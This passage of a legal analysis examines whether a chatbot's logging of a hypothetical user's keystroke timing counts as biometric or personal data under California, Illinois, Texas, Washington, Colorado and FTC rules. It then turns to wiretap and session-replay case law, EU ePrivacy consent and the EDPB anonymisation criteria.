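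The list ends with the rhythms of typing and gait, followed by "sleep, health, or exercise data that contain identifying information". It isn't obvious whether that last phrase also applies to keystrokes.

American courts have two conventions for reading a phrase at the end of a list, and they conflict here. One applies the phrase only to the item just before it, which would be the sleep, health and exercise data. The other applies it to every item in a series of similar things. The first fits better because there is no comma before "that", and because "data that contain" is a natural phrase, while "a rhythm that contains information" is odd. The limit also matters more for sleep and exercise data, since a step count alone gives little indication of who took the steps.

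Washington's 2023 health privacy law uses nearly the same words as California's but leaves out sleep, health and exercise data. It covers "keystroke patterns or rhythms and gait patterns or rhythms that contain identifying information". Because only keystrokes and gait remain, "that contain identifying information" must apply to gait and almost certainly applies to keystrokes too. Washington's drafters may have thought the phrase already applied to keystrokes in California's law, or they may have wanted to add a limit that California's law lacks.

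In California the dispute rarely affects the outcome. A company can use Nora's rhythm to establish her identity only if the rhythm contains something that identifies her. If the company doesn't use it that way and doesn't plan to, the log already fails the condition about use.

### Sensitive information and the right to limit its use

California gives people extra rights over sensitive personal information, which includes "the processing of biometric information for the purpose of uniquely identifying a consumer". This purpose requirement is close to the one in Article 9 of the GDPR, but it adds little in California because the state's definition of biometric information already depends on a similar purpose. As in Europe, it could be unclear whether verification counts as identification. Sensitive personal information also includes information that a company collects and analyses about someone's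 health.

California's restrictions are much milder than those of Article 9. A company may use the information without asking first, and the consumer may then tell it to limit that use. Under section 1798.121, set out in the *Text of the California Privacy Rights Act*, a company that receives such a request can still use the information to provide the service people reasonably expect and for several other purposes on the law's general list.

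Two of those purposes matter for chatbots. One is security, so Nora probably couldn't stop a company from using her typing template to catch an intruder on her account. The other is verifying or maintaining the quality of a service and improving it, and a laboratory could say that training its next model on her sensitive data does this. "Internal research for technological development" is on the general list but isn't among the purposes still allowed after a request to limit. The laboratory would therefore have to present the training as improving an existing product, which would be hard to defend for an experimental model unconnected to the chatbot Nora uses.

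In 2024 California added neural data to the sensitive category. McDermott's *California Amends Key CCPA Definitions* tells companies to treat it as biometric, but the statute lists it separately. The statute defines neural data as information from measuring nervous system activity and excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". A Parkinson's score computed from Nora's key hold times may reflect the state of her nerves, but it is not neural data because it is inferred from her typing. It would still be sensitive as health information.

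### Deidentified data

California excludes deidentified information from the definition of personal information. The information must be such that nobody can reasonably use it to infer anything about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to one. The company must also do three things:

- take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate the information with a consumer or household
- publicly commit to keeping it deidentified and not trying to reidentify it, except to test whether the deidentification works
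- bind everyone who receives it, by contract, to the same rules

The 2019 version set four conditions, all concerning only the company's own conduct. The company had to have technical safeguards and internal rules against reidentification, take steps to prevent accidental release, and not try to reidentify anyone. The 2020 amendment added the public promise and the contracts with recipients.

The coded log that the company gave to a university isn't deidentified in the company's hands, because the company kept the key and can use it to identify R-19. If the company destroys the key, removes her text and keeps only rounded durations, the data itself could qualify as deidentified. But however anonymous the durations are, the exemption applies only if the company also makes the required public commitment. The GDPR doesn't require one.

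The CCPA applies mainly to for-profit businesses. Most universities are not run for profit, so their only duties would come from the contract.

### The closed lists in Illinois and Texas

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires a company to publish a retention policy and get a written release before it collects a biometric identifier. The law defines an identifier as "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". The list is complete because the definition uses "means" rather than "includes".

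A second term, biometric information, covers information in any form, but only if it is based on one of the listed identifiers, so it doesn't cover typing either. BIPA also expressly excludes writing samples and written signatures. Handwriting is the closest older equivalent of typing rhythm, and a legislature that excluded it is unlikely to have meant to cover keystrokes without saying so.

The Texas statute, in force since 2009, lists almost the same identifiers, but refers to a "record" of hand or face geometry instead of a scan. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 exempts the use of biometric identifiers to develop or train AI, unless someone uses the system to uniquely identify a specific person. The statute has never covered typing, so the amendment matters to a chatbot company mainly for voices and faces.

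Besides its biometric law, Texas has a general privacy statute that protects information that someone can reasonably link to an identifiable person. Nora's account log would be personal data under that statute whether or not her typing is biometric. Illinois has no equivalent, so an Illinois user whose typing rhythm falls outside BIPA has much less other legal protection.

### What courts have said about behaviour

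The leading BIPA decisions concern faces, fingerprints, hands and voices. In Rivera v. Google (2017), a case about face templates made from photographs, a federal judge in Chicago described an identifier as "a biology-based set of measurements" that can identify a person, and treated the statute's list of identifiers as specific. Typing rhythm is a set of measurements that can help identify someone, but it is only loosely based on biology and isn't on the list.

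The closest case to one about behavioural data is Carpenter v. McDonald's (2022), in which a customer sued over an AI system that took drive-through orders. He alleged that it analysed the pitch, volume, duration and other features of his speech to infer details such as his age and accent. The judge let the main claim proceed because the alleged system could have captured a voiceprint. How someone speaks is partly behaviour, but the claim survived because Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act specifically lists voiceprints. If a chatbot analysed a user's voice in this way while they dictated a question, they would have an argument under the Act that they wouldn't have if they typed it.

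In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states considered "face signatures", strings of numbers that Facebook computed from photographs of people who didn't use the site. The court held that they were not biometric identifiers because they couldn't identify anyone. So even a measurement of a trait listed in BIPA can fall outside the law. If Illinois added typing to the list, a single seven-second pause would probably still not be a biometric identifier, for the same reason.

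None of these decisions concerned typing patterns. Someone suing over typing patterns under BIPA would have to argue that a keystroke log is a scan of hand geometry because fingers produce it. That argument is weak, since hand geometry is the shape and size of a hand, while a keystroke log records only when keys were pressed and released. People who object to keystroke capture have generally sued under wiretap laws instead.

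Plaintiffs could also sue under a general consumer protection law. Amazon and its doorbell company Ring are contesting a similar approach in a facial recognition case. According to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026), they argue that plaintiffs can't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers didn't authorise. If courts accept that argument, it will be even stronger against claims about typing data, which the Illinois and Texas legislatures left out of their biometric laws altogether.

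### Washington, Colorado and the broader definitions

Washington has two definitions of biometric data. Its 2017 statute covers data from automatic measurements of a person's "biological characteristics" that a company uses to identify a specific individual. It lists fingerprints, voiceprints, eyes and "other unique biological patterns or characteristics". The last phrase leaves the list open, but typing may not count as biological. The state's 2023 My Health My Data Act refers to "physiological, biological, or behavioral characteristics", which suggests that the legislature considers behaviour separate from biology.

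The 2017 statute also leaves out most security uses. It regulates enrolling people in a database for a "commercial purpose", which it defines to exclude preventing fraud, stopping the theft of services and protecting accounts. A company that built typing templates to catch people sharing subscriptions would therefore have two defences.

The 2023 Act lists keystroke patterns and doesn't require the company to use them for identification. The data must identify a consumer "individually or in combination with other data". Read literally, this could cover any measurement of behaviour stored beside an account number, since the account number identifies the consumer. A court would more likely require the typing itself to help identify the consumer. Even so, this is the definition most likely to cover a detailed keystroke log that nobody has used to recognise anyone.

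Colorado amended its privacy law in 2024, with effect from July 2025, to distinguish biometric identifiers from biometric data. A biometric identifier is data from measuring or analysing biological, physical or behavioural characteristics, if someone *can* process it to identify an individual uniquely. Biometric data is one or more identifiers that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification. The rules on written policies and consent apply to identifiers, even if the company doesn't intend to use them for identification. A Colorado company that keeps precise keystroke timings for debugging therefore can't rely on its purpose in the way a Californian company can.

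Other states define biometric data differently, which affects whether typing qualifies. Virginia's law, which many states copied, covers only biological characteristics used to identify someone. Oregon's definition also uses the word "biological" but lists gait as an example. Gait is behaviour, so typing has a better chance of qualifying there. Maryland's law covers data that can be used to identify someone, even if it isn't used that way. New Jersey's includes behavioural characteristics, but only when a company uses or intends to use them for identification.

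| Law | Operative words | Typing |
|---|---|---|
| California, original wording | "can be used" to establish identity | Named |
| California, current wording | "is used or is intended to be used" to establish identity | Named |
| Illinois (BIPA) | "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry" | Left out of a closed list |
| Texas biometric statute | "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or record of hand or face geometry" | Left out of a closed list |
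| Washington, 2017 | "unique biological patterns or characteristics", used to identify | Not named; doubtful |
| Washington, 2023 | "physiological, biological, or behavioral characteristics", if the data identifies a consumer | Named |
| Colorado, biometric identifier | "can be processed for the purpose of uniquely identifying an individual" | Not named; behaviour included |
| Colorado, biometric data | identifiers "used or intended to be used" for identification | Same |
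| Virginia | "biological characteristics", used to identify | Not named; doubtful |
| Oregon | "biological characteristics" that "allow or confirm" identification | Not named; gait is |
| Maryland | "biological characteristics" that "can be used" to authenticate | Not named; doubtful |
| New Jersey | "biological, physical, or behavioral characteristics", used or intended to identify | Not named; behaviour included |

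### Three uses of Nora's log

The next table covers only whether the typing record is biometric, for the three main uses from the European analysis. In each case, Nora is logged in and lives in the state concerned.

| Law | Raw key times, for debugging | Typing template, to detect account sharing | Pause lengths, as preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Yes | No |
| Illinois | No | No | No |
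| Texas | No | No | No |
| Washington, 2017 | No | Doubtful | No |
| Washington, 2023 | Arguably | Yes | Probably not |
| Colorado | Arguably an identifier | Yes | Probably not |

The answer for the template is "yes" in three of the six rows, although a company could build it from the same keystrokes in all six. The Colorado answer assumes the template can distinguish Nora well enough to meet the "uniquely identifying" requirement, for which the statute specifies no error rate.

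The first column is less certain. Colorado's statute covers data from "measurement" as well as analysis, and a list of key press and release times is a measurement. The company could still argue that a raw log can't identify anyone until someone extracts the features that distinguish a typist. To avoid this argument, a company could round the times to the nearest tenth of a second, which would still be precise enough to reveal a frozen text box.

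A preference label made from one pause isn't biometric under any of these laws, though it comes close on the most literal reading of Washington's 2023 Act. It can still be personal information. California's law covers the label as a record of how Nora interacted with an application, as long as the company could reasonably link it to her or her household. Virginia, Colorado and the other states with general privacy laws reach much the same result through the phrase "linked or reasonably linkable".

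### The Federal Trade Commission's definition

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has the broadest American definition. Its *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information*, adopted in May 2023, covers data describing physical, biological or behavioural traits "of or relating to an identified or identifiable person's body", whatever the company's purpose. It gives "typing pattern" as an example. The statement also covers technologies that estimate someone's age, personality or demeanour without identifying anyone. The law firm Benesch believes examples such as typing go "far beyond" earlier biometric laws.

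By this definition, all the keystroke timing in Nora's log is biometric information while she is logged in. But a policy statement isn't a law, so the FTC would still have to prove that a company broke section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

The FTC's statement describes half-truths as deceptive, such as telling people about one use of biometric information but not another. It cites the agency's 2022 complaint against Twitter, which collected phone numbers for account security and also used them to target adverts. A chatbot company that told users it measured their typing to block bots, then trained models on the same measurements, would invite a similar complaint.

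The FTC regards a marketing claim about real-world accuracy as deceptive if it rests on tests that don't reproduce real conditions. A vendor would be making such a claim if it advertised the 0.77% error rate from the Aalto sentence-copying data as its error rate for chatbot users.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits don't outweigh that injury. Nora can't avoid a measurement she doesn't know about, and the statement makes the same point about shops that secretly collect biometric information as people walk in. Substantial injury would be harder to prove, because using a keystroke log only to fix a text box does her no obvious harm.

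The FTC's *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* (Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya) appears to still be in place, though its future is doubtful. The FTC's page for it carries no notice of withdrawal but lists all three commissioners as former members. The agency has since abandoned one of the statement's themes, the 2023 warning that biometric systems could work less well for some groups and that discrimination could be an unfair practice.

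The FTC reversed its position on discrimination on 7 August 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, 2026). Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* concludes that section 5 isn't an antidiscrimination law. It also rejects the theory behind a 2022 case against a car dealer, which the FTC's biometric statement had cited in support. So if a typing system wrongly locked out older women more often than young men, the FTC would no longer treat the disparity itself as unfair, but advertising the system as unbiased could still be deceptive.

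A month later the FTC unanimously withdrew a different statement from the same period, on data breaches at health apps (Johnson, 2026, *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*). *Rescission of Policy Statement* (FTC, 2026) gives three reasons and calls each sufficient by itself: the statement's replacement by a formal rule, President Trump's deregulatory agenda, and a policy of avoiding unnecessary guidance. No formal rule has replaced the biometric statement, but the other two reasons would apply to it equally. Withdrawing it would remove the only federal text discussed here that names typing as biometric, but would not change section 5.

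### Who can sue, and for how much

A broad definition does little to protect Nora if nobody enforces it, and the laws that cover typing mostly don't let her sue. In the table, "per violation" can mean per person affected, which makes the totals hard to predict.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California | The privacy agency or the attorney general | Up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if it is intentional or involves a minor |
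| California, after some data breaches | The people affected | $107 to $799 each per incident, or actual losses if higher |
| Illinois | Anyone whose rights under BIPA were violated | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or actual losses if higher |
| Texas biometric statute | The attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington, 2017 | The attorney general | Up to $7,500 per violation |
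| Washington, 2023 | The attorney general or the people affected | The same penalties; for individuals, actual losses, which a court may triple within a limit |
| Colorado | The attorney general or district attorneys | Up to $20,000 per violation |

BIPA is widely used because plaintiffs don't have to show any harm. The Illinois Supreme Court decided this in Rosenbach v. Six Flags (2019), a case about a teenager's thumbprint at an amusement park. In Cothron v. White Castle (2023), it held that a company breaks the law again with every scan. White Castle had estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints. Illinois amended BIPA in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. If a chatbot company negligently made a voiceprint of Nora in each of 200 conversations, she could have recovered up to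 $200,000 under the old rule but could recover only $1,000 under the new one.

With 10,000 Illinois users, the company would owe $10 million in damages for the same negligence, or $50 million for recklessness. If it had made typing templates instead, those users could not recover any damages under BIPA.

California's general penalties go to the state. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1223 (Becker)*, the privacy agency has five years from a violation to bring a case, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties in court. Individuals can sue under the CCPA only after certain data breaches, and that right uses a narrower definition of biometric data from an older security law. That definition covers unique data from measurements of "human body characteristics", such as a fingerprint, that a company uses to authenticate someone. It doesn't mention behaviour or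 keystrokes. If hackers stole Nora's typing template, she would have to argue that her typing rhythm is a characteristic of her body, even though California's main definition explicitly includes it.

Washington's 2023 Act is the only state law in the table that both explicitly mentions typing and lets individuals sue over how a company collects data about it. They must sue under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which requires an injury to business or property, and it is hard to prove a financial loss from a log of key times. If Nora had paid for a subscription that she wouldn't have bought had she known about the logging, she might have a claim for the price.

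Public enforcement can still be expensive for companies. Individuals can't sue under Texas's biometric statute, yet Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle a facial recognition case. The FTC has less power to obtain money. Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) notes that, since the Supreme Court's ruling in AMG Capital Management v. FTC, the agency can't use its usual route to court to recover consumers' losses or a company's profits in section 5 cases.

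The Federal Trade Commission can seek an order requiring a company to delete models and algorithms built from improperly obtained data, as it did in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app. Privacy Security Academy considers it unclear whether the current leadership will keep using this remedy, but thinks it is too powerful to abandon readily. For a laboratory that had trained a large model on secretly recorded typing, losing the model could cost far more than any of the fines in the table.

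## Wiretap and device-access rules that apply to keystroke capture

Most American court rulings about recorded keystrokes come from wiretap cases. Wiretap laws restrict listening in on communications, and a European rule restricts reading information from people's devices. Both apply to the act of capture, so a company can break them even if what it collects is neither personal nor biometric data. The main American wiretap laws also let individuals sue, unlike most of the state privacy laws that cover typing.

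### Contents and records

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits using a device to intercept the contents of an electronic communication. It makes an exception if one party to the communication consents, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort.

California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is stricter. Section 631 prohibits reading "the contents or meaning" of a message in transit, or helping someone else do so, without the consent of everyone involved. The law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, according to Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. At that rate, 10,000 Californians with one violation each could claim $50 million.

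Federal law defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. In re Zynga Privacy Litigation (2014) is the main case distinguishing contents from records. When people clicked on certain adverts or games on Facebook, their browsers sent another company their Facebook ID and the address of the page they were on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was record information, which describes a message but isn't part of what the sender meant to convey. It added that a web address containing someone's search terms could count as contents.

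Under this test, the words of Nora's prompt are contents and the time she sent it is a record. The 218-millisecond gap between her "h" and her "a" also looks like a record, because she didn't mean to communicate it.

Keystroke timing can reveal some of the text, though. In 2001, Song, Wagner and Tian estimated that the gap between two keystrokes reveals roughly one bit of information about which keys were pressed. That helps an attacker guess a password but is far too little to read a sentence. A company that used a model to reconstruct words from timings would have a much weaker argument that it had captured only records.

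Yoon v. Lululemon (2021) applied the Zynga test to session replay, software that records visitors' typing, clicks and mouse movement so that a company can play back their visits. The judge held that the data, including keystrokes and clicks, wasn't contents in the way that the words of an email are. This is one of the most helpful rulings for a company that captures typing, but the judge didn't separate which keys someone presses from when they press them. The reasoning works for timing alone but works badly for the letters someone types into a chatbot, because together those letters are the message.

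California's CIPA also prohibits using a "pen register" without a court order, subject to exceptions such as consent. The term originally meant a device that logged the numbers someone dialled, and the statute covers "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". Plaintiffs now use the rule against website trackers. Mondaq's *Meta Pixel Case Survives Motion to Dismiss* describes a lawsuit over tax websites that included wiretap and pen-register claims about the same Meta tool. The pen-register rule fits keystroke timings poorly because they don't route or address anything, but it fits an IP address sent with them much better.

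### When a vendor counts as an eavesdropper

A company that runs a chatbot is a party to its users' conversations, and section 631 doesn't generally stop a party from reading messages sent to it. The risk arises when the company lets an outside vendor receive users' keystrokes.

California judges disagree about when a vendor counts as an outsider. Some treat a vendor that records only for the website as an extension of the website, like a tape recorder. Others treat a vendor as an outsider if it could use the data for its own purposes, even if it never does.

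In Javier v. Assurance IQ, the plaintiff filled in a form for an insurance quote while software from another company, ActiveProspect, recorded what he did. The website asked him to accept its privacy policy only at the end. In a nonbinding 2022 ruling, the Ninth Circuit held that consent must come before the recording. The trial judge then adopted the capability approach to vendors in 2023. Neither ruling settles whether keystroke timing counts as contents, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling is a problem for any chatbot that sends typing to a vendor before users consent.

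Ambriz v. Google (2025) extended the capability approach to AI services. People who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's call-centre software listened to their calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to staff. Google had promised in its terms not to train models on this data without its business customer's permission. The judge let the case proceed anyway, because a promise not to use the conversations didn't mean Google was unable to use them.

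Judge Susan Illston took the same approach in Taylor v. ConverseNow that August, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Taylor had phoned Domino's to order a pizza and thought she was speaking to an employee. According to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), she alleged that an AI vendor recorded her name, address and card details and used such recordings to improve its services.

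If a chatbot company sends users' typing to a bot-detection vendor, the vendor could therefore count as an eavesdropper merely because it is able to use the data to improve its own product. Running the software on the chatbot company's own servers, where the vendor can't access the data, would largely avoid this. But these rulings came early in their cases, when judges assume that the plaintiffs' account is true.

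### Who has suffered enough harm to sue

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm, a requirement known as standing. Showing that the defendant violated a statute isn't enough by itself. Since the Supreme Court's decision in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), judges have compared intangible harms with those American courts have traditionally recognised, such as the public disclosure of private facts or an offensive intrusion into private affairs.

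In August 2025, two appeals courts applied this test to Clarity, a Microsoft session-replay tool. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (Rakoff, 2025), Ashley Popa had browsed a pet-supplies website that used Clarity, which allegedly sorted the data it captured into more than 30 categories, including mouse movements and typed text. The Ninth Circuit found nothing embarrassing or private in the data about her and dismissed the case. It compared the software to a store clerk watching which aisles are popular with shoppers.

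In *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects to the comparison because a clerk probably wouldn't record a shopper's conversations, whereas session replay would. The objection is even stronger for a chatbot, where the typing is the conversation. Popa's lawyers argued that the law has long protected people's ordinary affairs from prying, as well as their sensitive ones. The court let its ruling stand, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*. But that ruling had left open cases about "sensitive medical or financial information", and many chatbot conversations contain both.

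The other case was *Amber Cook v. GameStop Inc* (Fisher, 2025), decided by the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania. Cook had searched a game retailer's website and added a product to her cart, but never entered her name or address. The court held that nothing Clarity captured, including her keystrokes, was sensitive or personal. It distinguished an earlier case in which a children's website told parents that it didn't collect personal information about their children, then allegedly collected it. A chatbot company that promised not to record typing but did would be in a worse position than GameStop.

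The Third Circuit returned to session replay in May 2026, in *In re BPS Direct, LLC; Cabela's, LLC Wiretapping Litigation* (Freeman, 2026). According to the plaintiffs, software on two outdoor retailers' websites captured data at millisecond intervals, so it recorded text that visitors typed but never submitted. Six plaintiffs who had only browsed couldn't sue, but two who had made purchases could, because the software had captured their card details. The court compared the buyers' injury to an intrusion into private affairs, which doesn't require anyone to publish the information.

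None of these three judgments addresses timing separately from text. Still, they make it hard to bring a federal case over timing alone, since a list of intervals between keystrokes reveals less than a search for dog food. The capture may still be unlawful, because a court that finds no standing doesn't decide whether the company broke the law.

State courts can also have looser rules on the harm a plaintiff must show. In another of Popa's cases, about a search for pet stairs, the Third Circuit sent her claim back to a Pennsylvania state court even though the companies had already won twice before a federal judge, according to Inside Class Actions' *Stand Aside Third Circuit Throws Out Harriet Carter Gifts Federal Wiretapping Case* (2026).

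Later cases about website trackers have depended largely on what happens to the data. A judge dismissed a pen-register claim by readers of Politico over their device type, browser type and device fingerprints, finding nothing private in them (Inside Privacy, *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim*). But in January 2026 Judge Illston allowed wiretap and pen-register claims over cross-site tracking by OpenX to proceed (National Law Review, *Cross Site Tracking Survives*, 2026). In April a New York judge found plausible harm in allegations that trackers on CNN's website linked data to identifiable profiles that were then sold to advertisers (Mealey's, *CNN Loses Bid To Dismiss Claim That Its Website Tracks User Data*, 2026). Nora would therefore have a better chance if a vendor added her key times to an advertising profile than if it kept them in a file about frozen text boxes.

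### Trackers on ChatGPT's website

An earlier lawsuit, described in Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI*, alleged that OpenAI broke wiretap laws by collecting ChatGPT users' data. It also included a computer-hacking claim that focused on the users' metadata. The 2026 cases are narrower and allege that OpenAI helped Meta and Google receive information about what people asked.

Saje Lim filed one of the first such cases in federal court on 5 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). Lim dropped it on 13 May, before the court had ruled on the merits (p4sc4l, *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*). Amargo Couture filed a similar case in San Diego the same day.

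According to Bursor & Fisher, the law firm representing Couture, the topic of a user's ChatGPT question becomes the title of the browser tab. A Meta tracking tool on the page then allegedly sends the topic to Meta, along with cookies that contain the user's Facebook ID. The firm says Google's analytics tool also receives the topic, along with a scrambled version of the user's email address that Google can allegedly match to a profile.

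If this is accurate, the topics are much closer to contents than the page addresses in Zynga, because they reveal what someone asked. The allegations don't depend on keystroke timing, so even a win for Couture would give little guidance on how the law treats it.

On 19 August, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended complaint, arguing that the lawsuit presents ordinary analytics and marketing tools as eavesdropping and that Couture had accepted the terms of ChatGPT, Facebook and Google, which disclose these practices (MLex, *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping*, 2026). The company also says its policies expressly disclose that third parties may receive users' prompts (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

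Couture's amended complaint cites OpenAI's own marketing, a company report that calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" consulted by 40 million people a day (Drecksler, 2026, *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*). This could help with standing, since Popa left open the possibility of standing based on medical information. The judge tentatively set a hearing for 2 November, but no ruling appears to have been reported since.

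Recent decisions about other companies could support either side on consent. In August a judge found that the sign-up and chat screens of Grok, xAI's chatbot, don't give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms (Law360, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). The dispute was about where the user could sue, but a company that relies on its terms for consent would also have to show that users had proper notice of them. In September another judge dismissed a voiceprint case against Meta because the plaintiff had agreed to the company's use of his data when he signed up (Law360, *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*).

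Plaintiffs also have to specify what a company received. In July, a judge dismissed a case over Google's Gemini, with permission to amend, partly because the plaintiffs hadn't given enough detail about the data Google accessed (Law360, *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*). Someone suing over keystroke timing would face the same difficulty, because code visible in the browser doesn't show what the server keeps.

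### Europe's rule on reading a device

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which member states apply through their own laws, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or gains access to information already stored there. The rule is best known for leading to cookie banners. The CJEU held in Planet49 (2019) that it applies whether or not the information is personal data.

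The two exceptions to the consent requirement are access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication and access strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

In its Guidelines 2/2023, finalised in October 2024, the EDPB takes the view that a company gains access under the rule when it sends instructions to a device to get information back, which JavaScript on a web page can do. A script that reads key events and reports them to a server fits that description well. The GameStop judgment describes Clarity in almost the same way, as code that instructs the browser to send event data to a server.

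Under the EDPB's guidelines, information can count as "already stored" on a device however briefly it stays there, and it can come from programs running on the device. A key press therefore counts even if it exists in the browser's memory only for an instant. The rule also applies if the script turns the timings into a score and sends only the score. The EDPB reads "stored" broadly, and its guidelines don't bind courts. But under a narrower reading, a script that monitors someone's typing would be regulated less strictly than a cookie that stores their language preference.

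When Nora's prompt arrives 88 seconds after she opened the page, the server can record both times without retrieving anything extra from her laptop. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive therefore probably doesn't require consent for this server-side logging, but the GDPR still applies to the record if it is personal data.

Access is strictly necessary only if the service the user asked for requires it. Being useful to the company is not enough. Nora has asked for an answer, so the page can send her prompt. If she wants the chatbot to restore unfinished drafts, it can also save the text she types, but restoring drafts doesn't require recording how long she held down each key.

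Bot detection is harder to classify. Protecting a service from automated traffic helps keep it running, but most users never ask for the check. In 2023 the French regulator fined Cityscoot, a scooter-rental company, €125,000, partly for using Google's reCAPTCHA bot detector without users' consent. A company using a typing check that also supplied data for the vendor's own purposes would face a similar risk.

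Training a reward model doesn't qualify for the exception, because the chatbot can answer Nora without it. A company that wants to capture her keystroke timings for training therefore needs her consent under Article 5(3). A legitimate interest under the GDPR doesn't remove that requirement, which applies before the company has any data to process.

### What the Omnibus would change

The European Commission's November 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal would have moved the device rule into the GDPR where personal data is involved, and added exceptions for security and for measuring a service's own audience. It would also have let users set their tracking choices once, for example in their browser, and required websites to respect them.

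The Council rejected this approach in the position it agreed in October 2026, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The Council would keep the ePrivacy rules and lengthen the list of purposes that don't need consent, including audience measurement and the security of the user's device. Websites would have to wait four months before asking for consent again. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, so Article 5(3) still applies unchanged.

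Neither new purpose, as Rudl describes them, clearly covers capturing typing for a chatbot. A company can count its visitors without timing their keystrokes. The security exception might not cover bot detectors, because they protect the company's service more than the user's laptop, although the final wording could differ.

The Council also wants to make it easier to rely on legitimate interests when training AI on personal data. A May draft, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), made an exception "where other Union or national laws explicitly require consent", as Article 5(3) does. If similar wording survives, a laboratory could more easily train on data it already holds lawfully, but would still need consent to collect keystroke timings from the browser.

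### Nora's deleted sentence and her key times

Suppose the page sends each letter to a server as Nora types it, including a sentence about her father that she then deletes. The deleted words have meaning, so they would be contents if they were part of a communication, but it is unclear whether they are, because Nora decided not to communicate them.

In the federal case United States v. Ropp (2004), the defendant had allegedly attached a recording device to the cable between a colleague's keyboard and her computer. The judge dismissed the wiretap charge, even though the colleague was writing emails, because the device had captured signals only inside her own equipment. Nora's claim is stronger because the letters she types travel over the internet. The vendor could still reply that it received a draft, not a message. The BPS judgment mentions the capture of unsubmitted text, but the two plaintiffs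 who could sue had entered their card details to complete a purchase.

If only the chatbot company receives the sentence, Nora's section 631 claim probably fails, because she either never communicated it or communicated it to the company. She might do better with a claim for intrusion into her private affairs, which doesn't require a communication.

| Who captures the data, and why | The deleted sentence | The key times alone |
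|---|---|---|
| US: the chatbot company, for itself | Probably not wiretapping | Probably not wiretapping |
| US: a vendor able to use the data itself | A serious claim, if a draft counts as a communication | Probably a record; standing in federal court unlikely |
| EU: to restore drafts at the user's request | No consent needed | Consent needed |
| EU: to detect bots | Consent needed, since the check doesn't require the words | Unsettled |
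| EU: to train a model | Consent needed | Consent needed |

The table assumes that Nora hasn't consented to anything and that the vendor receives the timing of her keystrokes but not the letters she typed. If the vendor also receives her prompt, it can link her pause to her medical question. That health information would make standing much more likely in an American court, and the vendor would have the contents of her message however the law classifies the pause.

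## Whether behavioural data and trained models can be anonymous

If a company anonymises its behavioural records, the GDPR no longer applies to them, and the company can keep, share and train on them freely. The second half of the EDPB's draft Guidelines 02/2026 sets out a technical test for whether records are anonymous.

### The three criteria

The EDPB tests data against three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no combination of values unique to one person. A record is everything in the data known to relate to the same person, so it can cover many rows.
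- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data, not on general knowledge.

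Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. Data that fails one needs further analysis, because a record can be unique without identifying anyone. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but the survey can still be anonymous if nothing in the answers points to a particular person. In another example, a board game shop removes customers' names from its sales records. Some customers list the games they own on a public website, so someone may be able to link the two sets of records by matching the games.

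A company can apply the criteria in two ways. In the simplified approach, it ignores differences between holders of the data and checks only whether re-identification is possible at all. In the contextual approach, it assesses what each party that could realistically hold the data could do with it, and may wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous if it underestimates one of them. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if a problem appears.

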